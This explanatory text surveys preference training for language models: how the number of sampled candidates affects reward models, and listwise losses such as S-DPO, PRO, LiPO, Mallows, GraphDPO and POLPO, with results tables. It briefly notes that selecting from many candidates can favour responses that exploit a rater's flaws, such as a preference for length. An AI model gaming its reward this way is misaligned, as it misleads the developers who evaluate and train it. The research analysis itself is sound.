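Wide margins make a reward model easier to train, because an estimate can be off by more before it puts two responses in the wrong order. The drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that fewer pairs compare two weaker responses as K grows. Both responses in a pair can be from the lower half only if the best of the K candidates is. Out of 10,000 best-against-random pairs, about 2,500 have both responses in the lower half at K = 2, about 625 at K = 4, and most likely none at K = 16.

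In the earlier example of news summaries, the model wrote short accurate summaries (A) 10% of the time, rambling ones (B) 45% of the time, and ones with an invented fact (C) the other 45%. With best-against-random pairs, about 41% of prompts give a comparison of B with C at K = 2, but only 10% do at K = 16. In most of the other pairs at K = 16, B or C loses to A, which doesn't show whether B or C is better.

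Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss by the connectivity of the data:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big((\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big((\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward models that training could produce, and $\Delta f$ is the margin $f$ assigns to a pair. Connectivity is low when two reward models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. As K grows, best-against-random data comes to contain only links between the top response and each of the others, while best-against-worst data shrinks to a single link between the top and bottom responses.

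The error bound contains the term $1/(K^2 \lambda)$, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. Increasing K tightens the bound by raising $K^2$, but also loosens it by lowering λ, part of which can fall exponentially with K.

### What the experiments found

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 16 possible responses and a known reward. The reward model was a small neural network, and the test covered all pairs equally. With few training pairs, a larger K gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, K = 2 did at least as well as any larger K, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than K = 8.

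In a later experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a strong public reward model rated the responses. Drawing more responses per prompt (a larger K) again helped when there were few pairs. With K = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with K = 2, but required 32,768 responses rather than 16,384. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when pairs were few, and the two methods did about equally well when pairs were plentiful.

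In this experiment, K = 2 eventually matched the larger values of K but never beat them. Pukdee and colleagues suggest this is because the UltraFeedback test pairs depend less on comparisons between weak responses than the artificial test did. The reward model's design may also have contributed. It was a single linear layer on a frozen language model, so what it learned about good responses also determined how it ranked weak ones. A more flexible reward model could fit the top comparisons perfectly and still rank the weak responses badly.

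### Scarce labels or scarce generation

Based on these results, Pukdee and colleagues recommend drawing more candidates per prompt when labels are scarce, so that the model learns more from each label. When labels are cheap, as when a language model provides them, they recommend using a small K and more prompts.

Finding the best of K responses takes K − 1 comparisons, but the rule counts it as one label, however large K is. The paper justifies this partly by putting the work at no more than log₂ K comparisons, which is actually the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With 16 responses, the tournament has 4 rounds but 15 matches, and each match is a comparison.

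For human raters, the difference can reverse the advice. Suppose, as before, that reading a response takes a minute and comparing two takes ten seconds. For the same accuracy, the 2,048 labels at K = 16 would then take about 630 hours, and the 8,192 labels at K = 2 about 300 hours. A large K makes more sense when a rater can judge candidates at a glance, as with images, the example Pukdee and colleagues give. It also makes more sense when prompts are limited, for instance because a company has only a few thousand real customer questions.

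### Placing candidates where they are needed

Increasing K, the number of candidates, widens all margins at once. To widen a particular margin, a developer can change the mix of responses from which the candidates come. Pukdee and colleagues advise putting more candidates between the responses that the reward model must tell apart.

Suppose a harmful response is at the 10th percentile and a barely acceptable one at the 20th. At K = 4, the margin between them is 3 × log 2, or 2.1. If the developer adds mediocre responses until 30% of all draws fall between the two, up from 10%, their percentiles become 8 and 38 and the margin rises to 4.7. If the developer instead adds gibberish until it makes up half of all draws, the percentiles become 55 and 60 and the margin falls to 0.26. The margin depends on the ratio of the percentiles, so adding many very bad candidates shrinks the margins between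 all the better ones.

To test the advice, they made one band of responses more or less common before drawing the candidates. Each band covered 30 percentile points of the score range. By their procedure, a band that held 30% of the responses would hold about 68% after the increase, or 8% after the decrease. They trained reward models on 512 best-against-random pairs with K = 4, in three settings:

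- **Safety.** On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for harmlessness, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones hurt substantially. This fits the prediction, because the extra low-scoring responses fall between harmful and acceptable ones.
- **Mathematics.** On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, removing responses from the middle of the range helped and adding responses at the top hurt.
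- **General requests.** On UltraFeedback, concentrating responses in a band at the middle or near the top lowered accuracy, and thinning out that region raised it. General requests need distinctions across a wide range, so an even spread works better.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Each test pair matched a correct solution with the highest-scoring wrong one. The correct solutions averaged about 25 and the wrong ones about 15, but the model's ordinary solutions already clustered around 25. Removing some of those from the middle shifts part of the mix down into the gap between 15 and 25, as the theory recommends, but it also shifts part of it up, which doesn't help. Adding low-scoring solutions would have tested the theory more directly, but it wasn't the change that stood out. The rater was also unreliable, since it scored many correct solutions below wrong ones.

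### When the rater makes mistakes

Real raters make mistakes, which the theory leaves out. Suppose the quality of responses follows a bell curve, and the rater's score adds random error with the same spread. Such a rater orders 75% of random pairs correctly. A rough calculation shows how often the chosen response would really be better than the rejected one:

| K | Best against random | Best against worst |
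|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 79% | 89% |
| 16 | 86% | 99% |

Drawing more candidates (a larger K) makes the labels more reliable, especially when the best response is paired with the worst, because the two responses differ more in quality. An unreliable rater is therefore another reason to use a larger K.

Pace and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model on half of a set of human comparisons, and it agreed with people on 72.5% of new pairs, close to the 75% in the example. They used it to label new responses, then trained a new reward model on the human and automatic labels together. They measured how often this reward model agreed with human raters. They also had it pick the best of 64 summaries, and used a separately trained model to judge how often that pick beat a summary from the SFT model.

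| Training data | Agreement with people | Win rate of its pick from 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus automatic labels, K = 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random, K = 64 | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst, K = 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Automatic labels for ordinary pairs made the reward model slightly worse, while best-against-worst pairs improved it on both measures. Policies trained by reinforcement learning against the improved reward model were also better. Pace and colleagues saw no decline up to K = 64, though they expected that a very large K might select responses that exploit flaws in the rater.

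Selection favours such responses. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats this as a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate to be an overestimate. In the bell-curve example, the response the rater scores highest out of 16 is on average only about as good as the true best of six. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of language models that judge research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking a sound piece of work from a set with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed alternative. A larger K can thus make a pair's label more trustworthy but the chosen response less likely to be the best in the set.

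The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If a rater likes long answers, the longest of 16 has a good chance of winning each time, and no value of K removes that preference from the data.

### Whether to reject the lowest-scored response

Pukdee and colleagues studied the reward model but not the effect on the final policy. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied that effect with DPO. They sampled K responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and trained the same model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 23.8 before training to 31.9 with K = 2, 45.2 with K = 5 and 46.9 with K = 20, but was lower with larger K, at 43.0 with K = 60 and 42.0 with K = 400.

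The rejected response turned out to be the problem. With 400 candidates per prompt, Xiao and colleagues kept the highest-scored response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one:

| Score of the rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3 |
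| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |

They recommend rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean, which in most cases also worked best for three other models with 200 candidates. For this model, though, anything from the mean to two standard deviations below it did nearly as well. It matters more to avoid rejecting a response almost as good as the chosen one or the very worst of a large set.

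Xiao and colleagues found that pairs containing the lowest-scoring of 400 responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They attribute this to overfitting, because the lowest-scoring response is an outlier. They also argue that a large difference in reward saturates the loss and leaves little to learn. DPO's loss doesn't use the reward model's scores, so this argument holds only if the policy also separates these pairs easily, which the low training loss suggests.

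Their practical method is to choose the best of all K responses and reject the worst of five random ones. Scores mostly kept rising with this method as K went from 5 to 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but for a bell curve it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. The difference hardly matters, because the results in the middle of the table are so similar.

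With this method, a larger K improves the chosen response without necessarily making the rejected response worse, as it does when the best response is paired with the worst. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected response had little effect on DPO, and they likewise attribute the benefit of more candidates mainly to better chosen responses. They cite earlier DPO experiments by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

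When several candidates score equally badly, a developer can also use the probability the model assigned to each before DPO to choose which one to reject. Cai and colleagues tested this by drawing eight candidate programs per prompt and comparing the effects of rejecting more and less likely failed programs. They kept only prompts where the alternatives passed exactly the same fraction of tests and were similar in length. The model learned more from rejecting the less likely programs.

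## Training losses for choices and rankings

A developer who shows raters several responses but then trains with DPO on only one pair per prompt discards most of the information in the raters' answers. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a full choice or ranking, so developers can also use it to define a training loss for the full choice or ranking.

### Picking the best of K

DPO expresses the reward as $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt, plus a second term known as the implicit reward:

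$$s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}$$

It measures how far training has raised a response above its reference probability. Substituting both terms into the Plackett-Luce formula for a single pick gives

$$P(y_w \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{s_w} \, e^{\beta \log Z(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j} \, e^{\beta \log Z(x)}} = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

$Z(x)$ cancels, as it does for pairs. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

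$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq w} e^{s_j - s_w}\Big)$$

With K = 2 the sum has one term, and $\log(1 + e^{s_l - s_w})$ equals $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, which is the DPO loss.

Chen, Tan and colleagues derived the same formula from full rankings in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, and named the method S-DPO. They added up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every ranking that starts with the chosen item, of which there are six for four candidates. The sum simplifies to the formula above, so the loss does not depend on the order of the items the user passed over.

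Suppose that partway through training, the condolence messages A, B, C and D have implicit rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The formula then gives A a 45.5% chance of being the rater's pick, B 27.6%, C 16.7% and D 10.2%. A secular rater picks B, so the loss is −log 0.276, or 1.29. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta \Big( (1 - p_w) \, \nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \sum_{j \neq w} p_j \, \nabla \log \pi(y_j|x) \Big)$$

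where $p_j$ is the probability that the formula assigns to response $y_j$. Training pushes B up with a weight of 0.724 and pushes A, C and D down with weights of 0.455, 0.167 and 0.102. The strongest downward push lands on A, the response that the model wrongly favours.

A developer could instead split the pick into "B over A", "B over C" and "B over D" and add up three DPO losses. The downward pushes on A, C and D would be 0.622, 0.378 and 0.269. The correction would be less focused on A, which would receive 49% of the total downward push instead of 63%. The push on B would also grow from 0.724 to 1.269, because each pair raises B separately. Switching between the two losses will therefore probably require adjusting the learning rate.

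Chen and colleagues designed S-DPO for recommender systems. When a user clicks on one film, the system draws the rejected films at random from those the user didn't click on. Most of these are easy to rule out, so it helps that the loss concentrates on the few that the model ranks too high. The assumption that the user prefers the clicked film to all the others is less justified here than in a rating task, because the user may never have seen the others.

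### From one pick to a full ranking

For a ranking, the loss adds one term for each place that the rater filled in. With the responses numbered by rank and $m$ places reported, it is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Setting $m = 1$ gives the loss for a single pick, and $m = K - 1$ gives the loss for a full ranking, since the first $K - 1$ places determine the last. If the rater in the example ranks the messages B, A, C, D, the three terms are 1.29, 0.46 and 0.47, for a total of 2.23. The table shows how strongly each version of the loss affects each message's score.

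| Rater's answer and how the loss treats it | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is best, one choice among four | 1.29 | −0.455 | +0.724 | −0.167 | −0.102 |
| B is best, three pairs | 1.76 | −0.622 | +1.269 | −0.378 | −0.269 |
| B then A, top two | 1.75 | −0.084 | +0.724 | −0.399 | −0.242 |
| B, A, C, D, full ranking | 2.23 | −0.084 | +0.724 | −0.021 | −0.619 |
| B, A, C, D, six pairs | 2.75 | −0.171 | +1.269 | −0.269 | −0.829 |

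Training on one pick, the top two or the full ranking pushes B up equally, but the downward push is distributed differently. A single pick mainly pushes down A, the strongest rival. If the rater also ranks A second, the loss gains a second term that pushes A up and nearly cancels the first term's effect on it. The full ranking barely changes C, because C wins the last comparison, and most of the downward push falls on D, because D loses all three. Much of a full ranking's effect is therefore to lower the probability of the worst response, which may already be rare. All of these losses depend only on differences between implicit rewards, so they can decrease even while B becomes less likely, provided the other responses' probabilities fall faster.

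Song, Yu and colleagues trained on full rankings with a loss of this form, called PRO, in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. PRO scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens instead of the implicit reward, and it uses no reference model. The ranking loss therefore does not keep the policy near its starting point. They add an SFT loss on the top response, with a weight that rises from 0.05 for two candidates to 0.8 for five.

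LiPO, another method for ranked lists, uses a family of losses from research on search engines. One version adds up the Bradley-Terry losses of all the pairs in a single training step, much as InstructGPT's developers did for their reward model. Others weight the pairs by their importance to the ranking. Both PRO and LiPO assume a strict order from best to worst.

### Do longer rankings train better models?

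The most detailed comparison comes from Tang and Feng, who trained with several kinds of answer on the same candidates. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model ranked them. For ordinary DPO they kept only the best and the worst. They also tried the Plackett-Luce losses above and a second family based on the Mallows model, in which only the order of the rewards matters. The probability of picking $y_w$ is

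$$P(y_w \text{ is best}) = \frac{\phi^{d}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}$$

where $d$ is the number of candidates that the model ranks above $y_w$, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the amount of noise. With $\phi$ = 0.5 and four candidates, the model's top response wins 53% of the time and the next ones 27%, 13% and 7%, however large or small the gaps between them. Maximizing this probability means reducing the count $d$. Training can't follow the slope of a count, so Tang and Feng replaced it with a smooth version:

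$$L = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{j \neq w} \sigma(s_j - s_w)$$

They estimate $\phi(x)$ from how uncertain the model's token predictions are, which gives more weight to prompts where the model is sure of itself.

The Mallows loss gives large errors much less weight than DPO does. If the rejected response's implicit reward is 5 units higher than the preferred response's, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum. The weight in the Mallows loss is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the rewards are equal and is below 0.01 here. This limits the harm from mislabelled pairs, but it also means that the loss does little to correct the model's serious mistakes.

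The table gives the main results. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical prompts. Its score is the share of answers that a judge model picks over GPT-4's, with no correction for length.

| Loss | Answer used | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best over worst | 40.24 | 41.24 | 32.6 |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.47 | 33.02 | 29.6 |
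| Plackett-Luce | Best of five | 48.08 | 41.33 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two | 47.69 | 40.12 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | Best over worst | 48.71 | 39.33 | 36.5 |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.17 | 39.19 | 36.3 |
| Mallows | Top two | 53.01 | 41.95 | 37.2 |
| Mallows | Top three | 52.59 | 41.05 | 37.7 |
| Mallows | Full ranking | 51.08 | 39.92 | 37.4 |

The best method beats DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval's raw win rate but by only 0.7 points after the correction for length, so most of the raw gain seems to come from longer answers. The results also depend on the judge. The table uses GPT-4.1-mini, but when GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, the best method scored 25.8 and DPO scored 25.9.

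Most of the gain comes from changing the loss, rather than from training on choices or rankings instead of pairs. Switching from DPO to the Mallows loss on the same pairs adds 8.5 of the 13 points. With GPT-5-mini as judge, this pairwise version scored 27.4, higher than any version trained on choices or rankings. With the Plackett-Luce loss, training on the second-place response as well as the first made almost no difference.

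Results on other models were mixed. On the length-controlled measure, Gemma-2-9B scored lower than with DPO (55.6 against 58.0), while Mistral-7B scored higher (29.6 against 23.3). On Arena-Hard, the two methods were within a point of each other for both models.

On AlpacaEval, ranking only the top two responses worked better than longer rankings, while on Arena-Hard, ranking the top three was slightly ahead. The raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.7 points, too large to separate the top two from the top three. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to order correctly and that asking for them burdens annotators. The experiment used no human rankings, so it can't show what human raters would do. Its results are consistent with the idea that a reward model's ordering of middling responses is mostly noise.

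Splitting rankings into pairs is common, but DPO did poorly when trained on all the implied pairs. The top two of five responses imply seven pairs. Training on them took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for ordinary DPO and 3.5 for the ranking losses, and the model was 8 points worse on the length-controlled measure. Tang and Feng offer no detailed explanation. The top two responses appear in four pairs each, so the model may overfit to them, as InstructGPT's reward model did at first. Another possible cause is that several of the pairs compare two good responses.

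Song and colleagues reported larger gains from longer rankings, but most of the gain came from adding better responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs of human-rated conversations and scored the results with a separate reward model. With the original pairs, SFT on the preferred response scored 48.8, DPO scored 52.8, and PRO, their ranking loss, scored 55.4. Adding a third response from ChatGPT raised PRO to 68.0, but it also raised SFT to 63.8 when SFT used the highest-scoring of the three responses, without any ranking loss. When the third response came from Alpaca, a weaker model, DPO scored 59.3 and PRO 58.7.

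### When the ranking is wrong

A longer ranking also gives the rater more places to make a mistake. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, guard against this by mixing the ordinary loss with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1 - \rho) \, L(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho \, \max_{\text{rankings}} L$$

Here $\rho$, the degree of distrust in the label, is the weight on the worst possible ranking. Four candidates have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than 3 million. The worst can be found without trying them all, because Wu and colleagues proved that it is always the reverse of the model's own order. In the example, it is D, C, B, A, with a loss of 4.94. At $\rho$ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 2.23 + 0.05 × 4.94, or 2.36. The second term grows as the implicit rewards spread apart, so it discourages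 the model from assigning too much probability to any ranking.

The loss was tested on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt and deliberately corrupted labels. The metric was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the model's ranking matches the uncorrupted ranking and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Training labels | Model | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
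| Clean | Qwen3-8B | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | Qwen3-8B | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response on top in all | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Wrong response on top in all | Qwen3-8B | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

With clean labels, using the full ranking helped only the larger model. The robust loss gave a clear improvement only when every ranking had the wrong response at the top, and no developer would knowingly train on labels with that much error.

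In a second experiment, which is closer to practice, the model wrote its own candidates during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the robust term, going from two candidates to four did not consistently help. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 25.0% of the time with K = 2 and 23.8% with K = 4. Adding the robust term at $\rho$ = 0.05 raised these rates to 27.7% and 28.9%. The smaller model did best at $\rho$ = 0.02, so a developer would have to tune $\rho$.

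### Sets of good and bad responses

Some raters only sort responses into acceptable and unacceptable. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, turn this into a loss by asking how likely it is that the single best response belongs to the good set:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{good}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

With one response in each set, this loss reduces to DPO. Suppose a rater accepts A and B and rejects C and D. The probability that the accepted set wins is 73%, so the loss is 0.31, and training pushes A up with a weight of 0.167 and B with a weight of 0.102. A gets the larger weight because it already scored higher. If A scores far above the other three, the loss can approach zero even when B scores no higher than C.

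When the labels come from a reward model, Gupta and colleagues put responses that score above the prompt's average in the good set and all others in the bad one. A weighted version of their loss gives more influence to responses far from the average. Because the split is relative, good responses can end up in the bad set. For example, if four responses score 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, the average is 8, so the last three are put in the bad set.

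A stricter reading of the same answer is that every good response beats every bad one. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, start from that condition. Under Plackett-Luce, its exact probability is a sum over all possible orders of the good responses, which is two orders in the example but more than 3.6 million for ten good responses. They replace it with

$$P_{\text{Mult}} = k! \prod_{i \in \text{good}} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

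where $k$ is the number of good responses. They proved that this never exceeds the exact value, so lowering the new loss also lowers a ceiling on the exact one. In the example the exact probability is 40% and the substitute is 25%. The bad responses tighten the approximation if the model still rates them highly.

As a side effect, the replacement reverses the earlier pattern, so training now pushes B up by 0.448 and A up by only 0.090. The loss pushes down any good response that holds more than a $1/k$ share of the total. The rater gave no order among the good responses, but the loss is lowest when they have equal shares. This could be an advantage for a developer who wants varied outputs.

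The tests of Mult-DPO used recommendation data, where one user may like many items. On data from the book site Goodreads, a 3-billion-parameter model was scored on how near the top of its list the liked books appeared. It scored 0.087 with DPO, 0.118 with S-DPO, 0.125 with the pairwise version of LiPO and 0.129 with Mult-DPO. Results varied considerably between preference losses, but the best was only slightly better than the stronger of two SFT methods, which scored 0.125.

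Raters may also grade each response on several qualities. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, convert the grades for each quality into a probability distribution over the candidates and take a weighted average. Their method, λ-DPO, trains the policy's own distribution to match:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p^{\lambda}_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad p^{\lambda}_i = \sum_q \lambda_q \, p^{(q)}_i$$

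Here $p^{(q)}$ is the distribution for quality $q$, and the weights $\lambda_q$ add up to 1. If the distribution for helpfulness puts 60% on A and 20% on B, and the one for honesty puts 20% on A and 60% on B, equal weights give a target of 40% for each. A single pick is the special case where the target puts 100% on one response.

Sun and colleagues vary the weights at random when training with λ-DPO, but the model still learns a single compromise. It never receives the weights as an input, and the loss is linear in the target, so training on random weights amounts to training on their average. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that users can choose their own trade-off without retraining. To make the trade-off adjustable, a developer would have to give the model the weights along with the prompt. λ-DPO averaged 1 to 5 points more than DPO on six benchmarks, but these test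 knowledge and reasoning and don't measure whether a model balances helpfulness against honesty.

### Comparing responses within a sampled group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no chosen response. The policy writes K responses to a prompt, and a program or reward model gives each one a reward. The update then depends on how far each reward lies from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

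This number is the advantage, and std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the others. If one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58.

The ratio is three to one, the same as for the best-of-four loss when all implicit rewards are equal (0.75 up and 0.25 down). The two methods therefore push the policy in the same direction at the start of training. They differ later because the best-of-K gradient shrinks once the policy separates those particular responses, while GRPO samples a new group and compares again.

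If all K rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal about which response is better. This happens often when a task is very hard or very easy. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in a group with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. With 32 attempts, the probability drops to 19%. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time succeeds on all eight attempts with the same 66% probability.

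Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO also risks magnifying trivial differences in reward. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This can't happen with a correctness check that gives only 0 or 1, but a reward model gives even near-identical responses slightly different scores.

### Ties and partial orders

Automatic checks often leave responses tied. If two of four solutions are correct, a loss that requires a strict ranking forces an arbitrary order on the two correct solutions and on the two wrong ones. Starting from equal implicit rewards, the full-ranking loss would push one wrong solution down by 1.08 and the other by 0.08.

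*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by arranging the responses in layers and comparing each one only with those in lower layers. For each response above the lowest layer, its method, GraphDPO, computes the best-of-K loss over that response and all those below it, then averages these losses. With two correct and two wrong solutions, each correct one gets an upward push of 0.33 and each wrong one a downward push of 0.33. With two candidates and no tie, GraphDPO is the same as DPO.

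The table shows the percentage of problems solved by 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 trained using several losses with K = 8. The losses did not include the optional term that trains on known correct solutions.

| Loss | What it compares | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | Each reward with the group average | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
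| PRO | Strict ranking | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | Strict ranking | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| Multi-preference optimization | Good set and bad set | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| GraphDPO | Each response and all worse ones | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

On GSM8K, GraphDPO's score rose from 88.8 with two candidates to 92.0 with four, but only to 92.4 with eight. The older losses are harder to rank because their order changes between benchmarks.

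For programs, Liu and colleagues built the layers from the fraction of tests passed. This ranks some pairs of programs that the individual test results don't clearly order. Suppose program 1 passes the first two of three tests, program 2 only the third, and program 3 only the first. Program 1 is clearly better than program 3, because it passes the same test and one more. Program 1 also ranks above program 2 by the fraction passed, even though program 2 passes a test that program 1 fails.

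Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use only the first kind of comparison. Their method, POLPO, adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all rankings consistent with it. Three of the six rankings put program 1 above program 3, and their probabilities sum to

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_3}}$$

Program 2 drops out, leaving the DPO loss for the other two. With several overlapping comparisons, the loss is no longer a sum of DPO losses. Computing this loss for groups of eight programs added less than 0.1% to the training time.

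A small experiment shows why it can matter which tests a program passes. The task was a variant of FizzBuzz, in which a program must print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and both words for multiples of both. Among the test inputs from 1 to 60, only 33 requires both words. After about 154,000 sampled programs, a policy trained by GRPO on the fraction of tests passed got 98% of inputs right on average, but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly, compared with 99% for POLPO. When the reward was 1 for a perfect program and 0 otherwise, GRPO never learned the task within the budget, because almost every group contained only failures.

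The gains on real programming problems were smaller. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 44.7% when trained with POLPO and 42.5% with the better version of GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model the scores were 67.9% and 66.6%, and repeated runs varied by about half a point to a point. POLPO also has a version of GRPO's problem. If each program in a group passes a test that the others fail, none of them is clearly better and the model learns nothing from the group.

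Yamashita and colleagues also tested GraphDPO, using their own rule for deciding which program is better. Liu and colleagues had found GraphDPO four points ahead of GRPO on APPS, but in this test it solved 21.8% of the introductory problems and GRPO solved 23.6%. GraphDPO was also slightly behind on MBPP, but ahead on two tests of following several instructions at once. The models and the comparison rule differed from those in the original experiment, and the APPS result comes from a single training run, so the lead Liu and colleagues found may depend on the set-up as much as on the loss.

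## When lowering rejected responses harms the model

DPO and the ranking losses built on it depend only on the differences between responses' scores, so the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose a model is asked whether it agrees with a statement and can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes". The developer prefers the milder "No" to "Never" and trains on that pair with DPO at β = 1.

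| Answer | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.16 | −1.44 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | −2.30 | −5.58 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | −3.00 | −0.27 | 5% | 76% |

"No" drops by 1.28 and "Never" by 3.28, so the gap between them grows by 2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. The model now usually gives the opposite of the answer the developer wanted.

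In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the probability of chosen responses likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained.

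Their explanation starts with how a model computes logits. The model multiplies its hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far, by a separate vector for each token. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In the example, the vectors have one coordinate for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is (2, 0), "No" is (−2, 0) and "Never" is (−3, 1). Subtracting the rejected "Never" from the chosen "No" gives (1, −1), which points toward agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. Moving the hidden state by (1, −1) raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 2 and 4, which produces the table above.

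Lowering the probability of rejected responses can also make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

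### Why the rejected response dominates

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's loss can approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. The loss uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so the same change has a larger effect on a smaller probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%, a tiny decrease in the rejected probability lowers the loss four times as much as an equal increase in the chosen one. If the rejected probability is 1%, the decrease lowers the loss 40 times as much. Training changes the model's weights rather than these probabilities directly, so the ratios don't determine what a real model will do. But when Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, both probabilities fell, and the lost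 probability went to other responses.

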